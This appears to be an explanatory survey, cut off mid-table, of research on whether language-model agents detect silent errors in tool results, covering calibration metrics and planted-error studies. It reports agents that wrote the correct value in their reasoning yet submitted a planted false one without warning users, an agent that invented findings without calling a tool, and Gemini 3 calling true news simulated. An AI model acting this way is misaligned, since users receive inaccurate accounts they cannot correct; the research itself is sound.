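# Whether language models can check the results their tools return

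## What a model receives from a tool and what checking it would take

A large language model is a program that predicts which token, a word or part of a word, is likely to come next in a text. On its own, it can only produce text, so developers connect it to tools such as a search engine, a calculator, a program that runs code, a company database, or a second language model that does part of the task. A model that works through a task with such tools is called an agent. Tools fill gaps in what the model learned in training, but they sometimes return wrong results, usually in the same form as correct ones. How likely the model is to detect an error depends on what information it receives.

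### One tool call

Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for programmers who build on its Claude models, describes tool use as a loop. The application sends the model the user's question and a list of tools, each with a name and a schema describing the inputs it accepts. The model replies with a structured request that names a tool and supplies the inputs. Software outside the model runs the tool, then sends the model the whole conversation again with the output added. The loop repeats until the model's reply contains no tool request. Some tools, including web search, run on Anthropic's own servers. In either case, the model doesn't run the tool or receive its code.

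OpenAI's documentation for its gpt-oss models shows the same loop at the level of tokens. A user asks about the weather in San Francisco. The model writes the name of a weather function, the input "San Francisco" and a special marker. The runtime stops the model at that marker, looks up the weather and adds a message to the text. The message's header holds the function's name, and its body reads `{"sunny": true, "temperature": 20}`. The model resumes from there.

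That short string is the tool result. It doesn't include the time of measurement, the weather station that produced the number, or the unit. The model has to take the unit from the tool's description, where Celsius is the default. The function's name in the header is also text that the runtime wrote.

Some formats carry more information. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of a specification for connecting tools to models, allows a result to include structured data that must fit a declared schema, and a flag that marks errors. In one example, a weather tool must return numbers for temperature and humidity and a string for conditions. A temperature of 2.25 would fit this schema even if the correct value were 22.5. The error flag covers failures that the tool itself detects, as when a booking tool rejects a departure date in the past. Such failures are explicit errors, as are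 timeouts and error codes. A silent error is a wrong result that is well formed and carries no error message, so it fits the schema and the flag stays off.

### Truth, origin and faithful reporting

Three questions about a tool result are easy to confuse: whether it is true, whether it came from the named tool, and whether the model reports it faithfully. For example, a working connection to a weather service with a broken sensor can deliver a genuine result that is false, and a forged message can happen to contain the right temperature.

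A model cannot see where a result came from, because the runtime supplies the entire conversation. By default, Anthropic's API does not store the conversation between requests, so the application resends the full history each time, and earlier assistant messages in that history need not have come from Claude. This has ordinary uses, but it also lets an application show the model a call it never made and a result no tool returned.

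An agent's report can be wrong even when its tools work perfectly. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a study of whether agents recognise when they should not act, describes two cases in which a more accurate tool would not have helped. In the first, the agent was given records that could not be true because of the locations involved. Google's Gemini 3 Flash called a verification tool that checked only whether the times were consistent, accepted its approval and reported that everything was in order. None of the eleven models given this case challenged the impossibility. In the second, a disaster-relief task, the testers removed the tool for checking whether supplies were available, and the agent invented its findings without calling any tool.

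### Ways to check a result

Suppose a model asks a code tool for 4,817 × 263 and gets back 1,266,781. The right answer is 1,266,871, so two digits have been swapped. The model can expose the error by recomputing the product from its partial sums. Quicker tests may miss it. The last digit is right, and the size is about right, since 4,800 × 260 is roughly 1.25 million. The schoolroom test of adding up the digits also passes, because swapping two digits leaves their sum unchanged.

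A model can also compare a result with what it learned in training, which works for a national capital but hardly at all for this morning's temperature. Or it can check whether the result is consistent with its context, such as whether the rows of a table add up to the stated total or whether a date falls after the event it is supposed to precede. This check can catch more errors when the tool returns more information. *RSure-Agent* (2026), a paper on agents that analyse satellite and aerial data, uses tools that return source evidence and intermediate results along with the answer. It notes that a tool returning only a final result leaves less to verify.

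Recomputing a result, comparing it with prior knowledge and testing it for consistency are internal checks. They use only the model's weights (the numbers set by training) and what is already in its context. Recomputation is internal only if the model does the work itself. Sending the sum to a second calculator is an external check because it brings in new information.

The model or the runtime can also check a result against a second source, which helps to the extent that the two sources make different mistakes. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) separates "evidence tools" such as web search, whose output is open-ended and noisy, from "verification tools" such as a code interpreter, whose output is deterministic. The second label is a little too strong here, because a deterministic tool that runs a faulty program will return the same wrong number every time.

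A tool can also return a certificate, extra data that lets a simple program confirm the answer. If a tool reports that 1,266,871 is not a prime number, it can include the factors 4,817 and 263, and the program can confirm the answer by multiplying them. Finally, the runtime can confirm a result's origin with a receipt, a signed record that the call took place and returned particular data. A receipt for the broken weather sensor would be valid even if the reading was wrong.

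### Calibration and discrimination

When no check can settle whether a result is right, a model can still state how confident it is. Researchers judge these statements by their calibration and discrimination. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so 70% of the results it gives 70% confidence should be right. It discriminates well if it gives right results higher confidence than wrong ones.

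The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts answers into bins by stated confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

If a model gives 60 answers at 90% confidence and gets 48 of them right, the gap between its confidence and its accuracy is 10 points. If it gives 40 more at 70% confidence and gets 28 right, the gap for those is zero. The expected calibration error (ECE) weights each gap by its share of the answers, so here it is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0, or 0.06.

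The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes it as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Ties count as half, as *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) specifies, so an AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

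A model can have a good ECE and a poor AUROC, or the reverse. If a tool is right 95% of the time and a model attaches 95% confidence to every result, then over 1,000 results the model's ECE is zero, but its AUROC is 0.5 because every comparison is a tie. A user with time to recheck 50 results would have to pick them at random, and would find two or three of the 50 errors on average. A model that instead gives 60% confidence to every correct result and 40% to every wrong one has a poor ECE of 0.40, but its AUROC is 1, and the user could find all 50 errors by rechecking the results marked 40%.

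The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. It responds to both properties, but it still favors the first model, which scores 0.0475 to the second's 0.16. When errors are rare, a model can score well on this measure without locating any of them.

This happens in real training runs too. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen3-8B with a reward for correct answers and a Brier penalty on its stated confidence. ECE fell during training, but AUROC did not rise, because the model had only shifted its confidence among a few frequently used values until the average matched its accuracy. Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, asked models from four families, without tools, how confident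 they were in their own answers. AUROC was between 0.28 and 0.36, which is worse than chance, and the models were most confident about their fabrications.

### When the model and the tool disagree

A confidence figure always depends on the information available. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) ask a model for its confidence twice, once after it reads the question and again after it has reasoned and answered. Similarly, before a tool returns a result, the best estimate of how likely that result is to be right is the tool's general reliability. Once the result arrives, the model can compare it with the answer it would have given alone, and should adjust its estimate.

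How far it should move can be calculated. Suppose the model's own answer is right 80% of the time and the tool's is right 95% of the time, their errors are independent, and they never give the same wrong answer. The table shows how often each combination occurs, with a second column for a tool that is right only 60% of the time.

| | Tool right 95% of the time | Tool right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
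| Both right (they agree) | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| Tool right, model wrong | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| Model right, tool wrong | 0.04 | 0.32 |
| Both wrong (they disagree) | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Chance the tool is right when they disagree | 0.19/0.24, about 79% | 0.12/0.52, about 23% |

With the better tool, a disagreement lowers the probability that the tool is right from 95% to 79%. The model should still go with the tool, because keeping its own answer at every disagreement would lower its overall accuracy from 95% to 80%. With the poorer tool, the model should keep its own answer. Under these assumptions, the model should follow whichever is more reliable, the tool or itself.

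Comparing the two tools' results is useful even when it never changes the answer. A model could always adopt the better tool's result but state 100% confidence when the tools agree and 79% when they disagree. Its ECE would be zero, the same as for a model that always states 95% confidence, but its AUROC would be 0.9 instead of 0.5, because all the errors are among the 24% of results on which the tools disagree.

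These results depend heavily on the assumptions. The 80% figure is an average over questions, and a model that could tell which questions it knows well would do better. When the model's own answer is 99% reliable and the 95% reliable tool disagrees, the tool has only a 16% chance of being right. The assumption that the model and the tool make errors independently matters even more. Suppose a false claim is common on the web, so it appears in both the model's training data and the pages a search tool returns. In the extreme case, the model shares all of the tool's errors. The tool is then always right when they disagree and right only 94% of the time when they agree, so agreement is a reason to trust the tool's result slightly less.

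There is also the question of where the 95% comes from. Lymperopoulos and Sarathy (2025), in *Tools in the Loop*, treat a tool call as a chain: a prompt x leads to a call a, the call to a result z, and the result to a final answer y. They measure uncertainty as entropy, written H, which is larger the more widely the possible outcomes spread. For questions that the model could hardly answer alone but finds almost obvious once it has the result, the total comes to approximately

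H(y | z, x) + H(z | a)

The first term is how much the model's final answers vary after it has read the result, and the second is the tool's own uncertainty. If a model repeats a false result every time it is asked, the first term is zero, so only the second can warn of the error. The authors assume that the tool's uncertainty is known. That is reasonable for a classifier that outputs probabilities, but the weather message above gives no measure of uncertainty.

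The Bayesian procedure loses its advantage without a figure for each source's reliability. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) tested an agent memory that weighs conflicting statements by the reliability of their sources. When every statement was given the same fixed reliability, the memory scored 67.1, below the 73.5 of a rule that simply keeps the latest value. When the reliabilities reflected how trustworthy each source was, it scored 100, against 74.3 for the simple rule. A developer can instead ask the model to judge the source. A prompt in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) does this by telling the model to revise its earlier answer more when the source is more reliable. The model then needs to start with a sound estimate of each source's reliability.

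### The limit of internal checks

The disagreement helped in the example because it is more common when the tool is wrong than when it is right. Take that difference away and no internal check can work. Let E stand for everything the model has to go on, its weights and its whole context including the tool result. Bayes' rule gives the odds that the result is true:

P(true | E) / P(false | E) = P(true) / P(false) × P(E | true) / P(E | false)

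If E is equally likely whether the result is true or false, the last factor is 1 and the odds stay unchanged, at 95 to 5 for the better tool. If this holds for everything the tool returns, any score the model computes from E has the same distribution for true and false results, however long the model reasons, and the AUROC is 0.5. The model can then do no better than state the tool's general reliability, as the model that says 95% every time does.

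*Global Coherence* (Heng, 2026) proves a related theorem about actions. A decision-maker can guarantee a valid action only if some action is valid in every situation consistent with what it observes. If k situations look alike and each needs a different action, no strategy, even a randomised one, succeeds more than 1/k of the time in the worst case. Heng also tested this with a language model. In each task, three teams commit, revert and re-apply changes to a shared setting, and the model must name the current version. The model solved 40 of 40 tasks when it could see the last event. When that event was hidden, leaving three possible histories, it solved between 12 and 17. Longer reasoning, reviewer roles and majority votes did not bring it significantly above chance. Adding one sentence that stated the missing event restored the score to 40 of 40.

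Mason and Anand make a version of this argument about honesty. Suppose a user asks what Dr. Yamamoto's 2021 study concluded about mitochondrial decay. The honest response is to give the conclusion if the study exists and to decline if it does not. A model that has only the question behaves the same way in both cases, so it cannot give the honest response more than half the time in each. They extend the argument to training. If whoever grades the model lacks the resources to check for fabrication, the grade is the same in both cases, and the model cannot learn from it which response was honest. This problem does not arise when the grader knows the truth, as researchers do when they plant the errors themselves.

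This reasoning depends on premises that may not hold for a given tool and error. One premise is that false results look like true ones, but many do not. A wrong number may have the wrong sign or be a thousand times too large, and then E is no longer equally likely for true and false results.

The limit also applies only when the model's weights hold nothing that bears on the answer. Often they do hold something, and then a model that accepts a false result has failed for another reason. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, found that 14 models carried a plausible false search result into their final answers on an average of 56.4% of the questions they had answered correctly without searching. A model may also hold information that doesn't appear in what it writes. Mason and Anand detected a model's own fabrications from the spread of its token probabilities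 with an AUROC of 0.757, far better than from its stated confidence, but they did not measure false tool results.

Stating the tool's general reliability as a fallback works only if the model has an accurate figure for it and that figure applies to the question. A search tool that is right 95% of the time on geography may do much worse on last week's news.

The last premise is that the model gets no further observation. Heng's theorems also cover the case where it does get one. Another tool call helps exactly when its result separates situations that looked alike before. A single bit can be enough to separate a true result from a false one, provided that the bit is reliable and comes from outside what the model already has.

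## Agents given altered search results, reports and calculations

Researchers can test whether a model uses its own knowledge by planting a false value in a tool result and comparing the agent's answer with the one it gives without the tool. In September 2026, Yang and colleagues at Seoul National University ran this test on 14 models with three tools: a web search, a program that runs Python code, and a second language model working as a sub-agent. For each tool, they started with a correct result and changed only the part relevant to the answer, so every planted error was silent.

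### How the researchers altered the results

The search questions came from FreshQA, a set of factual questions labelled by how often their answers change. Of the 418 questions, 147 have answers that never change, 127 have answers that change slowly and 144 have answers that change fast. The agents wrote their own queries, and each search returned up to five real results. Before the agents saw these results, another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, rewrote them to support a false answer that the researchers had chosen in advance.

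The false answers were of three kinds: plausible, transplanted and nonexistent. For a question about the German chancellor, the plausible answer was Olaf Scholz, a former chancellor. The transplanted answer was "11", the correct answer to a different question in the set. The nonexistent answer was a made-up name, Teslan Fengrave. For dates and numbers, a nonexistent answer was an absurd value, such as the year 54543 in place of 1971.

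The rewriting covered every passage that bore on the answer, and the researchers dropped any result that still contained the correct answer. An agent that reworded its search would usually find the same false answer. These conditions are harsher than on the ordinary web, where a bad page often appears alongside good ones.

In the sub-agent task, the agent had to summarise three named documents. The 45 documents used in the task were 15 well-known papers, 15 nineteenth-century novels and 15 papers that came out after every model's training data ended. The sub-agent sent back a five-sentence summary of each document, without the source text. In one version, the researchers replaced a headline claim with a false one. For example, they changed the summary of *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, to describe the Transformer as using convolution instead of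 attention. In another version, they kept the true claims and added a false one.

The code task had 300 arithmetic problems, 50 each for addition, multiplication, division, remainders, logarithms and powers. After the agent's program ran, the researchers' software changed every number in the output. For an error of p percent, it multiplied or divided the number by 1 + p/100, and on half the problems it also reversed the sign. With p = 25, a true answer of 200 becomes 250, 160, −250 or −160. The smaller errors had p between 1 and 100, with about half below 10, and the larger ones had p between 101 and 10,000. Each problem kept the same factor, so rerunning the program gave the same wrong number, but a program that printed 2 + 2 would have exposed the fault.

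### How often the agents used the false values

The adoption rate is the share of runs with a tool-delivered planted value in which the agent's final answer contains that value. A high rate may only mean that the model didn't know the answer, so the researchers also calculated an override rate. This is the adoption rate on questions that the model answers correctly without the tool in at least two of three tries. The table gives averages over the 14 models.

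| Tool and alteration | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|
| Search, plausible answer | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Search, nonexistent answer | 36.9% | 26.8% |
| Search, transplanted answer | 12.6% | 6.6% |
| Sub-agent, claim replaced | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Sub-agent, false claim added | 27.3% | 19.9% |
| Code, error of 1–100% | 35.5% | 33.5% |
| Code, error of 101–10,000% | 24.5% | 22.7% |

A simple program graded the arithmetic. A language model, Qwen3.5-27B, judged the other tasks, and the researchers compared its labels with those of three people. On search answers, the model agreed with the majority in 98.5% of 200 cases. It missed 3 of the 31 adoptions and reported no false ones. On the sub-agent summaries, it agreed with the majority in 94.4% of 126 cases, but in another 29 cases the three people gave three different labels. The sub-agent figures are therefore less certain than the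 rest.

How often the agents adopted false results depended on what the results contained. They adopted nonexistent answers about three times as often as transplanted ones, probably because an invented name at least fits a question that asks for a person. In the code task with smaller errors, they adopted 56.3% of the false values that kept the right sign, but only 14.7% of those with the sign reversed. They also adopted far fewer false sums (13.0%) than false logarithms (57.1%). The models mostly rejected errors that a quick internal check can catch, but accepted many that they could catch only by redoing the calculation.

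GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, adopted the false value for every logarithm, although about half of those values had the wrong sign. The four GPT models in the study solved between 85% and 94% of the arithmetic problems on their own, but when the executor returned a wrong number, they gave up a correct answer on 49% to 60% of the problems they could solve.

No model did well with all three tools. Muse-Glimmer-30B adopted 4.9% of the smaller code errors but 67.7% of the plausible search answers. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest adoption rate in search, at 41.1%, and adopted 8.3% of the smaller code errors, but it repeated 36.4% of the replaced claims in the sub-agent's summaries. Reasoning before answering helped the Qwen models but didn't solve the problem. It cut the larger model's adoption of plausible search answers from 75.7% to 57.7%.

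### Harder tasks and frontier models

Single facts and one-step sums are simpler than most real work, so Yang and colleagues also tested longer tasks with plausible alterations. On 60 search questions requiring two to four linked facts, three models averaged an override rate of 47.3%. On 871 arithmetic word problems, seven models averaged 21.4%, but Gemma-4-12B's rate was 1.1% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash's was 35.7%.

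The highest figure came from 60 multiple-choice questions about long documents. A sub-agent read each document and returned a report in which the researchers had changed one decisive sentence. Seven models adopted the false answer 94.7% of the time, with an override rate of 91.9%. This is weaker evidence of overreliance than it looks, because the agents had not seen the documents and had good reason to prefer a report from a sub-agent that had. Without the report, they chose the right one of four options only 40.3% of the time, so some of the correct answers that the report replaced must have been lucky guesses.

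Another test combined two tools. The agent had to look up a literary fact, find the matching number in a table and do a calculation with it. Six models got over 98% of these tasks right with correct results. The researchers then altered both tools' results, and either error alone was enough to make the answer wrong. Accuracy fell to 26.2% when a sub-agent supplied the fact and 19.8% when a search did.

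The researchers also gave 90 of the search questions to four frontier models: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6. They adopted the plausible false answer 48.9% to 59.3% of the time, and their override rates were 33.3% to 40.0%. Those override rates are below the main study's average of 56.4% but above the rates of its two Gemini models, 21.3% and 30.0%. The comparison is rough because each frontier model answered each question only once without the tool, so a lucky answer counted as knowledge. The samples are also too small to rank the four models. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Sonnet 5's override rate, for example, runs from 13.6% to 54.5%.

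### Noticing a conflict and acting on it

An agent that uses a false result may have seen nothing wrong with it, or may have noticed a problem and used it anyway. To distinguish these cases, the researchers took runs in which six models adopted a plausible false value and examined the reasoning before the final answers. A judge model marked whether the reasoning mentioned a conflict, for example by calling the result implausible, and whether it contained the correct value. Only the two Qwen models supplied their full reasoning.

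| Model and tool | Adopting runs | Mentions a conflict | Mentions the correct value | Warns the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-Think, code | 355 | 87.9% | 73.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-235B-Think, code | 173 | 96.0% | 64.2% | 6.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-Think, search | 731 | 49.9% | 17.6% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3-235B-Think, search | 670 | 59.3% | 28.5% | 0.0% |

These percentages cover only the runs in which the model adopted a false value. Each model did 900 code runs with the smaller errors, and in most of them it did not adopt one. Qwen3-30B-Think wrote the correct number in its reasoning and then submitted a false one in 259 of its 900 runs (29%), and Qwen3-235B-Think did so in 111 (12%). In those runs, the model's internal check was correct, but the model failed when choosing which number to report.

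The figures for conflicts are less reliable than those for correct values. The judge also counted remarks about rounding or formatting as conflicts, and the researchers checked its labels against human labels only for search. There, the labels matched in 87.8% of cases, and the judge tended to overcount conflicts. OpenAI and Google release only summaries of the GPT and Gemini models' reasoning. GPT-5.4-mini's summaries mention a conflict in 4.1% of the code runs where it adopted the altered result, but summaries may omit doubts that appear in the full reasoning.

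Other evidence suggests that the models detect more than they report. Nearly all of them called the code tool more often when its results were false than when they were correct. Yang and colleagues could also use three models' internal activations to tell the false results the models had accepted from the true ones.

Across search and code, at all levels of alteration, only 4.2% of the answers that contained a false value included a warning about it. Most of those warnings came from Muse-Glimmer-30B, which added one to 53.3% of its false search answers. Among the other models, the share was 1.5%.

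The wording of the task may be one reason models submit numbers that their own reasoning contradicts. The prompt for the code task included an instruction to use the tool to solve the problem, which a model could take as an order to report whatever the tool returned. Six of the models adopted 40.2% of the wrong numbers when the tool returned them, but only 1.8% when the user supplied the same numbers and no tool was involved. But the wording can't be the whole explanation. Adding an instruction to compare the tool's output with an independent calculation lowered adoption only to 31.2%, and the search prompt merely stated that a search tool was available.

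### When following the tool is reasonable

The agents were arguably right to follow their tools. Developers connect a search engine to a model because the search engine has information that the model lacks, and the agents had not been told that someone had altered the results. The study's numbers partly support this argument. Six of the models answered about 53% of the search questions correctly on their own and about 94% with unaltered results. Under the assumptions of the earlier calculation, the search result would be right in about 88% of its disagreements with the model, so a model with no further information should follow it.

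The override rate partly answers this argument because it excludes questions the model couldn't answer. But the model, unlike the researchers, doesn't know which of its answers are correct. A model that gets a question right in two of three tries may be quite unsure of its answer, and then following a search result is sensible. The sub-agent task has a more obvious weakness. Some models gave "correct" summaries of papers published after their training data ended, presumably by guessing from the title. The override rate for those papers was 49.4%, but a model should trust a report over its own guess. The rate was 18.8% for the well-known papers, which the models had a chance to learn about.

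Facts that never change are a better test, since the model's knowledge of them can't be out of date. Without a tool, all 14 models correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth. After reading altered search results, several answered Albert II, a monkey that reached space in 1949 but did not orbit. When 14 models agree on a fact this well known, a search result that contradicts them is much more likely to be wrong than they are.

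On average, the agents gave up 53.9% of their correct answers about facts that never change and 56.1% about facts that change fast. If they were deferring for good reasons, the gap should have been larger, because an agent has less reason to abandon a correct answer when the fact could not have changed. Two of the models differed in opposite directions. Gemini 3.7 Flash gave up 17.4% of its correct answers on unchanging facts and 34.4% on fast-changing ones, while GPT-OSS-20B gave up 80.6% on unchanging facts and 50.0% on fast-changing ones. Rational deference may describe the Gemini model fairly well, but it doesn't fit GPT-OSS-20B.

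Deferring to the tool is easiest to defend in arithmetic. A Python interpreter almost never gets a multiplication wrong, while the models got about 15% of the problems wrong on their own. If the two answers differ by a few percent, the model's is more likely to be wrong. But no working interpreter would return a negative product of two positive numbers, so this reasoning doesn't justify accepting one. It also doesn't excuse the agents' failure to tell users that a result was disputed, which is information users could act on.

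### Ignoring correct results

Agents also make the opposite error and discard a result they should have used. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, used 1,000 tasks in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate to measure how often this happens. In 750 of them, the model needs a tool, and the tool returns a value chosen to contradict what the model probably remembers. For example, a stock-price tool might return $247.83 when the training data suggest about $180. The other 250 tasks need no tool. A simple program and two judge models labelled each response by majority vote.

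Of the 19 models, 17 ignored the tool's result in 0.67% to 5.48% of the 750 tasks, Llama-3.1-70B in 11.17% and Llama-3.1-8B in 30.43%. The 750 tasks include those in which the model never called the tool. Among tasks with a call, Llama-3.1-8B ignored about 38% of the results, and those 17 models ignored at most about 7%. Almost every model skipped the tool more often than it ignored a result, in 12% to 29% of the tasks.

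The 17 better models ignored the tool's result at a median rate of 12.24% in finance and 0.68% in cybersecurity. Soni suggests that remembered share prices and market values may compete with the tool's figures. Both medians come from the simple program alone, which can mark a faithful paraphrase as a failure, so the finance figure may be too high. Empty or vague responses also counted as ignoring the result, though they don't necessarily show that the model preferred its own memory.

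The instructions in *ToolFailBench* probably kept the rates of ignoring tool results low. The finance prompt calls the tool's result "ground truth" and tells the model to report it even if it contradicts what the model remembers, although the values were invented. To a model, a false share price in *ToolFailBench* looks much like a silent error in the Seoul study, but Soni counts repeating it as a success, and Yang and colleagues would count it as a failure. An agent that copied every tool result would never ignore one, but it would also adopt every planted error. GPT-5.4-mini, which was tested in both studies, ignored 5.48% of the results in *ToolFailBench* and adopted 72.0% of the plausible false answers in the Seoul study's search tests. Its low rate of ignoring results therefore doesn't show that it can tell good results from bad ones.

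To test whether a model can reject false information without also ignoring true information, a study has to include both. An early example is *ClashEval* (2024), by Kevin Wu, Eric Wu and James Zou, which put passages directly in the prompt instead of using tool calls. When the passage was wrong and the model's own answer was right, Claude Opus followed the passage 31.3% of the time and GPT-4o 60.8%. When the passage was right and the model's answer was wrong, Claude Opus kept its own answer 4.2% of the time and GPT-4o 4.1%. Claude Opus was therefore much better than GPT-4o at rejecting false information, while accepting corrections at almost the same rate.

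Models sometimes ignore correct results too. *When to Trust Tools?* (2026) examined mathematical problems in which a tool returned the correct value but the model kept its own wrong one. These cases made up at least 15% of the errors for each of four models on each of four sets of problems. If a model got 20% of the problems in a set wrong, 15% of its errors would be 3% of all the problems in that set.

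### Disbelief about recent events

The clearest cases of a model disbelieving its search results would involve news that postdates its training. In January 2026, hours after the United States captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, ChatGPT told a *Wired* reporter that it had not happened, though it may not have seen any search results to reject. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026) reports that ChatGPT answered the same question correctly two days after the raid, once it searched the web. ChatGPT probably failed the first time because it is inconsistent about when it searches, a fault similar to the skipped calls in *ToolFailBench*.

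In November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried to convince Google's Gemini 3 that the year was 2025, but it insisted on 2024. According to Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'*, Karpathy showed the model news articles and screenshots of Google searches, and it accused him of trickery. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* adds that the model had no internet connection at first and accepted the date once it could look things up. The evidence it rejected therefore came from a user rather than from its own tools.

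Gemini 3 also doubted results from its own searches. The blog post *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, from February 2026, describes several examples. Asked who leads the US Department of War, the model correctly named Pete Hegseth, but wrote in its reasoning that the news it had found suggested "alternate reality or satire". In another case it called true search results "almost certainly simulated" and decided to answer from them anyway. The blogger found that despite such doubts it nearly always reached a reasonable answer. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* describes a similar habit of treating real situations as fabricated tests. A plausible cause is that in training data ending in 2024, almost every text set in late 2025 was a forecast or fiction.

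Gemini 3 repeated true results even after calling them fake in its reasoning, just as the Qwen models repeated false results after calling them wrong in theirs. If Gemini 3 had acted on its doubts, it would have rejected correct news. Acting on such doubts helps only if a model doubts false results more often than true ones. The Qwen figures come only from runs with false results, so they can't show whether the Qwen models do.

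## Faults placed in the middle of longer tasks

In most of the tests so far, the agent had little left to do once it had a tool's result. Many agents do longer tasks, calling one tool after another and using each result to choose the next step. Such an agent has to notice a wrong result while working on something else, change its plan and still finish the task. Researchers study this by placing a fault at a known point in a task and recording what the agent does next.

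### A broken calculator

*Tools Fail* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2024) describes an early version of this experiment with only one step. The researchers gave five models 300 arithmetic problems, such as 9 × (20 + 7), along with either the correct output of a calculator or a corrupted version. They corrupted the output by replacing a digit, adding or removing digits, or flipping the sign. GPT-3.5 solved 98.7% of the problems with the correct output but only 22.7% with the corrupted output, although it could solve up to 85.3% without a calculator. GPT-4's score fell less, from 97.7% to 76.0%.

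Some prompts included a short disclaimer that the tool could be wrong and a request to verify its output. When the models reasoned step by step, this addition raised GPT-3.5's accuracy with the broken calculator from 46% to 81%, and GPT-4's from 86% to 89%. With worked examples added to the prompt, GPT-3.5 reached 87% without the disclaimer.

The researchers also asked the models to accept or reject outputs, half of which were wrong, so guessing would score 50%. Without a disclaimer, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 judged 92% of the outputs correctly, and the weakest model, Command-R, judged 62% correctly. The larger models rejected most of the wrong outputs even on problems they couldn't solve themselves. But the models had only one output to judge and no other task.

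### One fault in a longer task

In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) tested whether agents notice faults while working on something else. The study used 24 tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated systems such as a file system, a trading account or a car. A typical task had five user requests and took about seven tool calls. The tools are ordinary Python programs, so Kraishan could alter one result without changing the rest of the simulation.

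Each faulty run contained one of four faults. Three were explicit errors: a timeout, a message that the tool was no longer available, and a rejected call, as if a parameter had been renamed. The fourth was a silent error, in which the call succeeded but Kraishan's software changed the returned value while keeping its type and format. It changed a number by 20 to 60%, dropped an item from a list or replaced a field. The fault occurred only once, usually early in the task, and the system behind the tool stayed correct.

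Six models completed 1,920 runs, including 384 without a fault. Kraishan left out 226 of the runs with a fault because the agent never made a call that would trigger it.

The study measured noticing, replanning and recovery separately. To measure noticing, a judge model read the tool call, the result and the agent's next message, then rated whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. The judge wasn't told which runs contained faults. An agent counted as replanning if its next action used a different tool or different inputs from the call that failed. It counted as recovering if the simulated system ended in the same state as in a fault-free run by the same model on the same task.

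| Fault | Noticed a problem | Recovered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 63.3% |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2% | 59.2% |
| Silent error | 58.8% | 60.4% |

Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of the runs with explicit errors and 58.8% of those with silent errors. They also raised false alarms in 26.8% of the fault-free runs in which the call had worked. These agents therefore doubt false results more often than true ones, which the Seoul study's figures on reasoning could not show.

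Some of the reactions counted in the 58.8% were probably false alarms too. If agents would have complained about 26.8% of the altered results even without the error, the silent error prompted a reaction in about 44% of the remaining runs. The same calculation gives 88% for explicit errors.

Recovery is measured only by the state of the simulated system, so an agent that reads a false fuel level and repeats it to the user can still count as having recovered, because it has changed nothing in the car. Only the missing tool clearly lowered recovery. Silent errors look almost harmless by this measure, because even two fault-free runs end in the same state only 63.3% of the time.

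Agents recovered about as often when they noticed a problem (55.6% of runs) as when they didn't (55.7%), but this comparison mixes different types of fault. When Kraishan controlled for the type of fault, noticing a problem raised the odds of recovery by about half. The effect was weaker and no longer statistically significant once Kraishan also controlled for differences between models.

### Error messages and content

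Kraishan concludes that agents react to error messages rather than to the content of a tool's results. The three explicit errors call for different responses, yet agents noticed them at almost the same rate. Timing doesn't explain the gap between explicit and silent errors, since timeouts and silent errors typically occurred at the same step.

The conclusion is too strong. Agents reacted to silent errors about twice as often as to correct results, and only the content of the results could have prompted the difference. Some silent errors may also have been impossible to notice. An agent can catch a fuel level that exceeds the tank's capacity, or a list that has lost an item since the last call, but it may be unable to tell that a share price is off by 30% if it has never seen the correct one. Many of the silent errors that agents missed (41%) may be of this kind.

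The labels are also imperfect. The judge model agreed with Kraishan's own labels on 85.9% of 92 runs, a kappa of 0.69. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), two judge models reached a kappa of only 0.58 when classifying agents' behaviour, compared with 0.91 when checking answers against the truth. Labelling errors are unlikely to explain a 32-point gap between explicit and silent errors, but they could matter for smaller differences.

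A fairer test of whether agents read content would use only errors that a careful reader could catch. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this with a benchmark called ToolMaze. Agents attempt each of its 400 tasks once without a fault and once with each of four kinds of fault. A fault is either explicit or silent, and either temporary, so that a second call works, or permanent. The researchers had a language model write the silent errors and told it to make them detectable with only common sense or basic logic. Examples include a negative price, a count of 10 beside an empty list, and a confirmed booking with no booking number.

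The table shows how often four of the nine models completed the tasks when the fault was temporary. For the results in the last column, the agent was warned in its prompt that tools might fail, asked to consider whether the data made sense, and told how to respond.

| Model | No fault | Explicit error | Silent error | Silent error, with warning |
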